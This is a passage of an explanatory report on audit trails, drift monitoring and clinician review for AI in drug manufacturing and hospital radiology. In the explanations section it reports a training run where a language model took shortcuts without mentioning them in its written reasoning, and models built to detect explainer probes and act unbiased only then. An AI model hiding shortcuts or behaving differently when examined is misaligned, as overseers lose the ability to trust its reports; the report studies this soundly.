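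The hospital may not be able to get some of this information itself. In *Task 3*, the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO) expects organisations to record how each version of a model changed and how that affected its outputs, but acknowledges that a buyer may have to get some documentation from the vendor. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the hospital also has to trust that the logged version name is correct.

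### Replaying a decision and reconstructing it

The draft Annex 11 defines an audit trail as a record that allows reconstruction, which means an investigator can use stored records to establish what happened. It does not require replay, in which an engineer runs the same model on the same input with the same settings and gets the same output.

Replay is still useful because it allows experiments. If the camera passed a cracked vial, engineers could brighten the stored image, rerun the model and see whether it catches the crack. They would need the original image, the model file and the surrounding software. Because of rounding, even a static model can give a slightly different score on a different processor, so a vial that scored 0.6001 may then score 0.5999 and fall on the other side of the threshold. It is therefore sensible to keep a working copy of the old computer setup along with the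 old model.

Most language models choose each word partly at random, so a replay may produce a different text. Say the model had a 10% chance of leaving an earlier lung collapse out of its summary, and did so on the night in question. A single replay would have a 90% chance of including the collapse, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the radiologist had been told about it. The investigator would need 22 replays for a 90% chance of seeing the omission at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Replays are a good way to estimate how often the model makes this mistake, but only the stored text can prove what the radiologist read.

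Engineers can turn off a model's random choice of words, but this does not always make the output repeatable. A supplier's computers handle many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change how the computers round numbers. A tiny rounding difference may change which of two almost equally likely words appears in the output.

Once a supplier withdraws a model, nobody outside the supplier can replay its decisions. The draft Annex 11 would require drug makers to agree on an exit strategy that leaves them in control of their data. The clause does not mention the model, so a drug maker could keep every log and still be unable to test it. For serious uses, the contract should also require the supplier to keep withdrawn versions available for investigations.

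Some investigations have to go further back, to the model's training. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving each training dataset and each training run its own identifier. If the X-ray tool kept mistaking skin folds for collapsed lungs, its maker could then find the X-rays used to train that version and check them for labelling errors.

### Are explanations good evidence?

The draft Annex 22 covers why a model gave an output, but only during testing. Under section 8 of the PIC/S text, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to a decision, such as the rejection of a vial. Where applicable, companies should use heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the result, or the SHAP and LIME methods. Someone reviews these features before the company approves the test results.

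SHAP divides a model's score among the input's features. It measures how much the score changes when each feature is added to every possible combination of the others, and takes a weighted average. Suppose the vial camera gives a defect score of 0.1 to a plain vial, 0.5 to one with a dark line, 0.3 to one with greenish glass and 0.9 to one with both. The dark line adds 0.4 on its own and 0.6 when the glass is already green, so its share is the average, 0.5. The green tint adds 0.2 on its own and 0.4 when the line is already there, so its share is 0.3. The two shares add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A reviewer who saw this should not approve the model, because the colour of the glass has nothing to do with cracks.

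Real images have thousands of pixels instead of two features, so the methods have to approximate. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heat-map methods on X-ray models, including one for collapsed lungs. In one test, they replaced the model's learned parameters with random numbers. A heat map that depends on what the model has learned should then change completely, but five methods failed this test on the collapsed-lung images. All eight failed at least one of the study's tests.

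*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at marking where an abnormality was. All seven did worse than the radiologists, and the best one fell furthest behind when the abnormality was small or had a complicated shape. This weakness matters for the X-ray tool because the edge of a collapsed lung is often a faint, thin line.

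A company can also manipulate explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes deliberately biased models that looked harmless when explained with LIME or SHAP. Both methods test a model on artificially altered inputs, so the biased models included a component that detected such inputs and gave unbiased answers to them.

Heat maps are therefore more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. If the colour repeatedly falls on chest drains, engineers can test whether the model relies on them by removing the drains from the images. The model may still be using something else even when the colour falls on the edge of the lung. When the tool misses a collapsed lung, the map may show nothing of interest.

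Language models can write out their reasoning, which looks more like the reason a technician enters in an audit trail. But a model can leave out what it actually did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This was a single run, which Google uses to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Still, a hospital cannot know whether something similar happened to the model it uses. It should store written reasoning as part of the model's output and never enter it as the reason for a decision.

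### What to keep, and who reads it

The audit log for the X-ray tool takes little storage. The film is already in the archive, so each log entry is a few lines of text. At 2 kilobytes an entry, a hospital that takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year would add about 40 megabytes a year.

If the vial camera inspects 300 vials a minute and takes ten 1-megabyte images of each, it produces nearly 3 terabytes in a 16-hour day. The factory could keep the scores for every vial, the images of all rejects and near-rejects, and a random sample of the other images. But it would then probably discard the images of a cracked vial with a confidently good score. Keeping every image until the quality unit releases the batch would at least cover problems found before then.

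Privacy is a bigger problem for hospitals, especially with language models. A full prompt may contain years of a patient's history, and logging it creates a second copy outside the main record, sometimes on a supplier's computers. Hospitals can avoid most of this copying by logging links to fixed versions of the documents instead, as long as they keep those versions. The log also shows how long radiologists take, to the minute. If managers use it to rank staff by speed, radiologists will have reason to accept flags quickly instead of thinking about them, so the hospital should decide in advance who may see the log and for what purpose.

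An audit trail protects patients only if someone reads it. Under the PIC/S draft, reviews should concentrate on the greatest risks, because reading every entry may be ineffective. People who were not directly involved in the work should do the reviews, normally before the company releases the batch. Staff must also be able to search and sort the entries.

A hospital could do something similar. If 400 of its 20,000 films a year show a collapsed lung, a tool with 90% sensitivity would miss 40, fewer than one a week, and a reviewer could look at every miss that was later discovered. With 95% specificity, the tool would also raise about 980 false flags a year, or 19 a week, and the reviewer could check a sample of those. The reviewer should include flags that radiologists marked as wrong, because some, like the one at 02:15, will have been right. A hospital with only one or two radiologists may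 need to exchange cases with a neighbouring hospital so that nobody reviews their own reports.

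## Can factory methods detect an AI system that is getting worse in use?

Factory methods can detect a failing model quickly if staff soon learn the right answer for a steady sample of cases. The vial camera meets that condition, because an inspector can re-examine a rejected vial the same day. The X-ray tool mostly doesn't, and a hospital that uses the same statistics may need months to notice a serious decline. It may also mistake a change in its patients for a fault in the model.

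### What a factory does after validation

In continued process verification, the last of the FDA's three stages, drug makers plot measurements such as fill volume over time and investigate when the results leave their normal range. The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S would extend this to AI models. A company would regularly monitor the model's performance to catch problems such as deteriorating lighting, and would define metrics for drift in the input data. Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the right answer, and it can lower performance.

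The draft also asks companies to consider letting a model label an item "undecided" when its confidence is very low. If the camera did this, a growing share of undecided vials would be an early warning that takes almost no effort to collect.

Complaints are a second source of information, but they are more likely to reveal false flags than missed findings. A radiologist who keeps opening normal films because of false flags will complain, but nobody will complain about a collapsed lung that the tool left at the back of the queue unless someone later checks what the tool did with that film. Either the charts or the complaints can start a corrective and preventive action (CAPA).

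### A control chart for the vial camera

Every process varies a little by chance. Quality engineers call this common-cause variation and distinguish it from special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change such as a failing lamp. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) applied this distinction to hospital AI and proposed monitoring models with control charts, the standard factory tool for telling the two apart.

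Suppose that each week inspectors re-examine 400 of the vials the camera rejected, and normally find 10% of them sound. The standard deviation of the weekly result is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. Engineers usually set the limits three standard deviations from the average, which here means 5.5% and 14.5%. Chance alone would push a week's result outside them about once in 370 weeks.

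This chart is very good at detecting large, sudden changes. If a lamp fails and the error rate jumps to 20%, the next week's result will almost certainly be above the upper limit. But if the rate rises only to 12%, each week's result has about a 6% chance of crossing the limit, so detection takes about 16 weeks on average. The chance that the change is still undetected after 16 weeks is more than one in three.

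A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds up the evidence from successive weeks. Inspectors would expect to find 40 sound vials a week at 10% and 48 at 12%. The chart adds each week's excess over the midpoint, 44, and keeps the total at zero or above. Suppose an alarm goes off when the total exceeds 20, and five weeks bring 49, 46, 51, 47 and 52 sound vials. The running totals are 5, 7, 14, 17 and 25, so the alarm goes off in the fifth week, although no week came close to the old limit of 58.

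The table compares several ways of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%. The figures are approximate.

| Method | False alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 400 vials a week, limits at three standard deviations | One in 370 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 400 vials a week, limits at two standard deviations | One in 22 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 400 vials a week, one result for every four weeks | One in 28 years | 11 weeks |
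| 1,600 vials a week, limits at three standard deviations | One in 370 weeks | Under 3 weeks |
| 400 vials a week, CUSUM chart | One in 400 weeks | 6 weeks |

Narrower limits are the easiest way to get a faster alarm, but staff who investigate two or three false alarms a year may stop taking alarms seriously. The CUSUM chart needs no extra inspections and hardly changes the rate of false alarms, so it is the best choice here unless extra inspections are cheap.

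A chart of rejected vials can't show whether the camera is passing more cracked ones. A result below the lower limit might look like an improvement in the vials when the camera is actually missing more defects. The factory can check for this by running vials with known defects past the camera and keeping a second chart of how many it misses.

### The same chart in a hospital

A hospital that takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, 400 of which show a collapsed lung, has much less data to plot. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, its AI tool raises about 26 flags a week, 19 of them false. The hospital would need nearly four months to collect the 400 flags that the factory reviews in a week.

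Missed cases matter more, and they are even rarer. Suppose the tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, so that it misses 80 collapsed lungs a year instead of 40. With 100 cases a quarter, the lower control limit is 81%. The quarterly result would fall below that limit a little more than half the time, so detection would take nearly six months on average. By then, the tool would have missed almost 20 extra cases.

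Even that assumes the hospital learns of every miss. A radiologist could look for misses by checking a random sample of the films the tool did not flag, but only about one in 470 of those shows a collapsed lung. At 100 films a week, the radiologist would normally find about one miss every five weeks.

Ten similar hospitals that combined their results would have about 330 cases a month and would almost certainly detect the fall to 80% in the first month. Pooling works when all ten have the same problem, such as a bad update. If the tool got worse at only one hospital, results from the other nine would mask the decline.

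Hospitals have some experience with routine quality control. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* mentions the American mammography programme as a possible model. That programme continually reviews equipment, staff and image quality. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* recommends checking higher-risk AI tools more often and also monitoring the clinicians who use them.

### When the right answer is late, missing or altered

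Control charts come from industrial manufacturing. Feng and colleagues point out that data there are more uniform and that companies have far more control over how they collect them. Hospital data violate the charts' assumptions in several ways.

Doctors investigate some patients more thoroughly than others. Suppose the hospital confirms every collapsed lung that the tool flagged but learns of only a quarter of those it missed. If the tool finds 360 and misses 40, its true sensitivity is 90%, but the hospital knows of only 10 misses and calculates 360 out of 370, or 97%. If true sensitivity then falls to 80%, the hospital calculates 320 out of 340, or 94%, and sees a drop of three percentage points instead of ten.

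Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. Predictions of 30-day survival, for example, take a month to check. Feng and colleagues suggest also monitoring how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival. A false alarm from this substitute does little harm, so the substitute doesn't have to meet the standards for substitute outcomes in drug trials. For the X-ray tool, the radiologist's report could stand in for a later CT scan, although radiologists also make mistakes, and some will have seen the tool's flag before reaching their conclusion.

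Treatment causes a harder problem, because it can prevent the event that a model predicted. Feng and colleagues give the example of software that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If staff respond to an alert with fluids or drugs and the patient's pressure stays normal, nobody can tell whether the alert was wrong or the treatment worked.

Suppose 60 of every 100 alerts would be correct if staff did nothing. In the first year, treatment prevents half of those episodes, so 30 alerts appear to be correct. As staff get quicker, they prevent 45 episodes, and only 15 alerts appear to be correct. A control chart would show a steep decline, even though the model was as accurate as before and patients were doing better. The vial camera doesn't have this problem, because rejecting a vial doesn't change whether it was cracked.

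The cleanest solution is to hide the alerts for a random group of patients and see what happens to them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this is ethically difficult, and few hospitals would withhold a warning they believed in. The alternative is to estimate statistically what would have happened without treatment, but such estimates depend on strong assumptions that would have to hold for as long as the monitoring lasts. The X-ray tool mostly avoids this problem because it detects a condition that is already present.

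A change in patient mix can also set off an alarm when nothing is wrong with the model. At this hospital, 2% of films show a collapsed lung and about 73% of flags are false. If the hospital opened a trauma centre and the share of films with a collapsed lung rose to 4%, 57% of flags would be false. If it took over an outpatient clinic and the share fell to 1%, 85% would be false. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in all three cases. Hospitals should therefore chart those two measures separately instead of the share of false flags, though even they can change if, for example, more patients arrive with small collapses that are hard to see.

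### A change in inputs is not the same as a loss of accuracy

Because the right answers are so hard to get, it is easier to monitor only the inputs and the model's scores. Software can compare this month's X-rays with last year's for brightness, scanner type, patients' ages and model scores. The comparison can run every day because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis.

An alarm from such a chart means that the films have changed, which doesn't necessarily make the tool worse. A new scanner, for example, may produce brighter images that the model still reads well. The tool's performance can also fall without an alarm. If radiologists start to report tiny collapses that they used to ignore, the films will look the same, but the tool will miss more of what the hospital now counts as a collapsed lung.

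Feng and colleagues distinguish between changes in how common the outcome is, changes in the inputs, and changes in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. They cite a model that predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. Its performance dropped when COVID-19 spread, because the epidemic affected inputs such as patients' breathing rate and how they arrived. A chart of accuracy alone would show the drop but not which kind of change caused it.

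They demonstrated their own method on simulated patients, with a hypothetical model that used blood pressure and heart rate to predict later blood pressure. At the 30th patient, the researchers changed the average starting pressure slightly and the relationship between the inputs and the outcome more strongly. They ran CUSUM charts on each input and on the model's errors, and the alarm came at the 35th patient. A delay of five patients is impressive, but the simulation had two clean inputs, a sudden change and an outcome available for every patient. Feng and colleagues noted that very few studies had tested continuous monitoring on medical data, and that most of those used simulations or a single private dataset.

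An X-ray has far more than two inputs. Engineers first have to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and the chart can't show a change that the compression discards. If they keep many numbers and chart each one, false alarms become more frequent. Twenty unrelated charts, each averaging one false alarm every 370 weeks, would together produce one about every 19 weeks.

Charts of which features a model relies on have a related weakness. They can show that an input has shifted towards values that the model weights more heavily, even though that input may have become less useful for predicting the outcome.

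Input charts are therefore best for deciding when to look more closely. If the films change, the hospital can have radiologists label a few hundred recent ones and measure accuracy directly. It should also have some films labeled at regular intervals, even when the charts show no change, because what counts as the right answer may shift without any change in the films.

### What hospitals notice and what they report

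Few hospitals seem to know how often their AI is wrong. ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

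The survey can't provide an error rate, because its sample is small and it captures only errors that people noticed. The most informative figure may be the 35% who were unsure, since many respondents work in jobs that would normally receive such reports. The survey also covered more than diagnostic devices, and the AI tools respondents encountered most often were those that write notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient.

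The American Hospital Association told the FDA in a letter (AHA, 2025) that rural and other safety-net hospitals may not have the staff for ongoing measurement, and that many have not adopted AI tools for this reason. It wants vendors to be responsible for the continuing accuracy of their products. This is unsurprising from an association that represents the buyers, but its position is also supported by the fact that a vendor can pool results from many hospitals, which a small clinic cannot do. Feng and colleagues want an independent body to do the monitoring, so that vendors don't judge their own products.

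The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). It can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had considered, and several similar reports about one product may justify an investigation. It can't show how often AI devices fail, because ten reports could come from a thousand uses or ten million.

AI errors are especially likely to go unreported. A nurse who finds that an infusion pump has stopped knows which device failed, but when the X-ray tool doesn't flag a collapsed lung, staff may blame the late diagnosis on a busy night and never think of the software. Few reports about a tool could therefore mean that it works well or that nobody connects the harm with it.

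The form adds to the problem. AHA complains that it has no fields for risks specific to AI, and suggests adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and current patients. Manufacturers could fill these in, but hospitals usually know little about the training data. It would be more practical to ask hospitals for the model's version, its output and what the clinician did, all of which a good audit trail already records.

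ECRI has opened its own reporting network to AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which gives busy clinicians more reason to report errors. The network still depends on someone noticing the error.

### The FDA's request for comment and what followed

On 30 September 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the agency asked the public how to measure AI devices in use. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that companies test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The questions fall into six groups:

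- **Metrics.** Which measures of safety, effectiveness and reliability do people use, how do they define and weight them, and over what period?
- **Methods.** Which tools and staff do they use for monitoring, and how do they balance automated checks with expert review?
- **Data.** Do they rely on health records, device logs or patients' own reports, how do they deal with gaps, and how do outcomes and users' feedback lead to updates?
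- **Triggers.** What prompts a closer evaluation, and how do they define and respond to a decline in performance?
- **Users.** How do clinicians' habits affect performance over time, and which design features, training or messages keep use safe?
- **Practical experience.** What were the barriers and incentives, and how do they protect privacy?

The FDA asked for methods that people were already using at scale with patients or health workers. It said the request was meant for discussion and did not change policy, and it took comments until 1 December 2025. A drug maker has to answer most of these questions for its own process before it sells a medicine, while the FDA was still asking what the usual answers were for AI devices.

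In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA considers whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That would be risky while monitoring is so weak, and the evidence before sale is already thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials.

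The agency also plans to finish its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life in the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The draft dates from January 2025.

The most concrete step is a contract for ECRI (2026) to monitor how AI devices perform in use. Participating hospitals will provide 12 months of operating data, and ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory and post the results on public dashboards, according to the Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). Pooled data could shorten the long delays that a single hospital faces. But hospitals that volunteer may be better equipped than most, and the project will still need a way to find the cases that a tool missed.

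### Corrective action without a single cause

When a chart raises an alarm, factory staff look for the cause, remove it and check that the problem has gone. Feng and colleagues recommend using the cause-and-effect diagram, a familiar tool, to look for the cause. Investigators write the drop in performance at one end and list possible causes on branches, grouped by type.

Finding and correcting the cause sometimes works as well for a model as for a machine. If a technician changed the scanner's compression setting in March and the model's misses began that month, the hospital can restore the setting and rerun the stored films.

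The search for the cause stalls when the problem is in the model itself. Suppose the tool misses collapsed lungs on X-rays of patients who are lying flat. The training set may have had few such X-rays, some of their labels may have been wrong, and the edge of the lung may be fainter in that position. Any of these could contribute, but engineers can't find a faulty parameter among millions and replace it. They can retrain the model with more of these X-rays and see whether it improves, but this may fix the problem without showing what caused it.

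A single miss may need no special explanation. A tool with 90% sensitivity misses one case in ten when it is working as specified, and a hospital that fully investigated each miss would run 40 investigations a year. The hospital should still look after the patient and record the error. It should start a full investigation when misses exceed a limit it set beforehand, or when they cluster in one group of patients or on one scanner.

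The quickest correction is often to change the threshold. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, flagging films with lower scores might restore it to 90%, but specificity might then drop from 95% to 90%, which would double the false flags to about 38 a week. Recalibration maps the model's scores to more accurate probabilities, but it doesn't normally change which films rank highest, so it can't help the tool distinguish a skin fold from a collapsed lung either.

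Restricting the tool's use is safer when the fault affects an identifiable group. The hospital could switch the tool off for patients lying flat and read their films in order of arrival. But these patients are often the sickest and have the most to gain from a faster reading.

Retraining can correct more complicated faults, but the new version needs approval through change control. Feng and colleagues warn that extensive retraining on limited data can make a model fit noise, and that training only on recent cases can erase what it learned earlier. They note that simple updates are often highly effective because hospitals collect cases slowly.

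CAPA also requires proof that the correction worked. A factory can run several hundred defective vials past the repaired camera in an afternoon, but the hospital would need about three months to see 100 new collapsed lungs. If the tool found 90 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 83% to 94%.

If other measures fail, someone has to withdraw the tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a device. The article treats overriding one output, suspending the tool across a unit and putting it back into service as separate powers.

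A drug company can reject a batch that fails its specification, whatever the alternative, but a hospital deciding whether to withdraw the weakened tool should compare it with the queue it replaced. At 80% sensitivity, the tool would still move 320 of the year's 400 patients with collapsed lungs up the queue, so withdrawing it could cause more delays in diagnosis than it prevented. The comparison changes if radiologists have come to treat unflagged films as safe, because the other 80 patients may then wait longer than they would have without the tool.

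## Can review by a clinician or operator make up for limited testing?

A hospital that cannot test a model thoroughly usually relies on a clinician to review its output and catch mistakes before they take effect, an arrangement called human-in-the-loop. This can make up for limited testing only if the reviewer catches the errors. Experiments give reason for doubt, because doctors who were right on their own often changed their answers to match a machine's wrong advice. Drug factories also depend on human review, but under conditions that are rare in a busy hospital department.

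### Why a quality unit's review is strong

A drug maker's quality unit is independent of production. In practice, whoever makes the final decision on a batch should have no production duties, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q7 on good manufacturing practice for active pharmaceutical ingredients* (2015).

eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires the quality control unit's authority and duties to be in writing, and lets it reject even products that another company makes under contract. The unit judges each batch against specifications it approved in advance, so a medicine at 94% strength fails a 95% limit regardless of the reason. It also has time, because eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the batch to wait for the unit's approval. A manager may want the batch shipped sooner, but another day's delay usually harms no one.

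A radiologist who uses the X-ray tool has few of these advantages. She is responsible for getting through the queue, and each minute she spends questioning a flag delays the next patient. She can disregard a flag but may have no power to suspend the tool. She has no specification for how clear the edge of a collapsed lung must be before she overrules the software. She sees the flag before the film, so her reading is not fully independent of the output she is checking. However, she can examine the film itself, while the quality unit works mostly from records, and she may know relevant history, such as the patient's fall from a ladder that morning.

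Hospitals could copy one feature of the factory system fairly cheaply. The ICH lets other departments release raw materials, provided the quality unit sets up and oversees the system. Similarly, radiologists could handle individual flags while a small group outside the department checked how well they were doing it.

### The Purolea warning letter

Review also depends on what the reviewer knows. In October 2025, a maker of homeopathic drugs told FDA inspectors that it used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, according to FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). When the inspectors pointed out that the firm had distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process, it replied that it was unaware of the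 requirement because the AI agent had "never told" it.

The FDA applied existing rules to the firm's use of AI. It cited § 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications, because the firm had not properly reviewed the documents its AI produced. It cited § 211.100, on production and process controls, for the missing process validation. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output.

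The case is weak evidence about the risks of AI because the firm had many ordinary failings. Inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the building. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes, had not tested its ingredients adequately, and was selling unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes. Its quality unit had failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. By the time of the letter, the firm had stopped making drugs.

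*FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, who doubts that the FDA objects to drafting documents with AI. She thinks the problem was that nobody reviewed the documents and nobody at the firm knew enough to see what was wrong with them.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. A reviewer can check every sentence of an AI-written procedure and find nothing false, even though a whole step is missing. To notice the gap, she must already know the rules or work from a checklist that did not come from the AI. Similarly, a doctor reading an AI summary of a patient's history can't see what the model left out unless she opens the old reports.

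### What draft Annex 22 asks in return for less testing

The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S accepts that a company may test a model less when a human operator makes the final decision. Under clause 3.3, the description of the model's intended use should then include the operator's responsibilities, and the company should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any other manual process. Under clause 10.5, the company should also keep records of the process. Someone may have to review or test every output according to a procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company tested the model.

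Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes using human review to make up for limited testing as a trade. In his experience, showing that a person reviews consistently is harder than testing software, because most teams have had far less practice at it.

Some kinds of review cannot make up for limited testing. Suppose the drug company tests the vial camera on 59 defective vials instead of 299. If the camera catches them all, the company can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 5%, rather than below 1%. An inspector who re-examines only the rejected vials cannot make up for the smaller test, because the vials with missed cracks are not among them.

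Human review works better for the X-ray tool, because a radiologist eventually reads every film, though perhaps only after the delay the tool was meant to prevent.

Reviewers who check outputs one at a time can also miss a pattern. This happened to Bhandari's client, whose AI tool never rated a packaging problem as high-risk. The tool searched for words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium rating when it did not find them.

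### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in an experiment with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set.

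| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The conditions may have exaggerated the effect. The radiologists had first seen ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which may have built their trust, and no patient depended on their answers. A rating in the wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing.

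Missed findings matter most for a triage tool. In an eye-tracking study of mammography, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancers.

A second check adds less protection when the reader tends to miss the same cancers as the model. Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers and a reader working alone misses 29%. If their errors were unrelated, about 3% of cancers would be missed by both (0.10 × 0.29). If the reader found only 39% of the cancers that the model missed, that share would double to about 6% (0.10 × 0.61).

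Doctors accept wrong advice from language models too, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since the errors affected only half the cases, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

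A common remedy is to show reviewers the evidence behind an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a model's answer with citations and let them revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

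In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, a citation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, so it's not a sufficient check. Similarly, visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI advice in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises.

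The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. A hospital that lets radiologists accept an AI flag with one click but makes them type a reason to reject it would therefore encourage them to accept it.

Warning reviewers about the particular case may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so an error all three shared could still receive a green rating.

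Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study that measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of examinations before the doctors began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall.

### When people and AI work well together

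Outside these experiments, harmful deference to AI can be rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. In 32 of these diagnoses (0.6%), the pathologist was less accurate after seeing the AI's answer. Of those 32, 12 (0.2% of all diagnoses) met a strict definition of adopting the AI's error.

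This rate is low mainly because the model was wrong only 120 times. If all 12 adopted errors were among those 120, the pathologists adopted about one in ten of the model's errors. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, as were half of those given to the altered group in the Pakistani trial. Those studies measured how people respond to errors, so their error rates are not estimates of how often people will meet errors in practice.

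The harm depends on how often the model is wrong and how often reviewers accept its errors. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers accept half of its errors, 1% of cases will go wrong. If the model is wrong in 20% of cases, 10% will go wrong. A hospital that has barely tested a model does not know its error rate, so it cannot tell how reliably reviewers need to catch errors.

The strongest evidence for combining AI with clinician review comes from Swedish breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists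 decision support (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). About 90% of examinations went to one radiologist (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*).

AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screenings or within two years of the last one were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), and chance could explain the difference. Sánchez reports that radiologists also had about 44% fewer readings to do, but notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

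Automation bias may well have led the radiologists in the trial to accept some wrong advice, but the comparison included any such mistakes, and the arrangement as a whole still found more cancers. This is much better evidence than separate claims that the software is accurate and the radiologists are careful. It applies only to this way of dividing the work, though, and a clinic that dropped the second reader for high-risk images would be using an untested arrangement.

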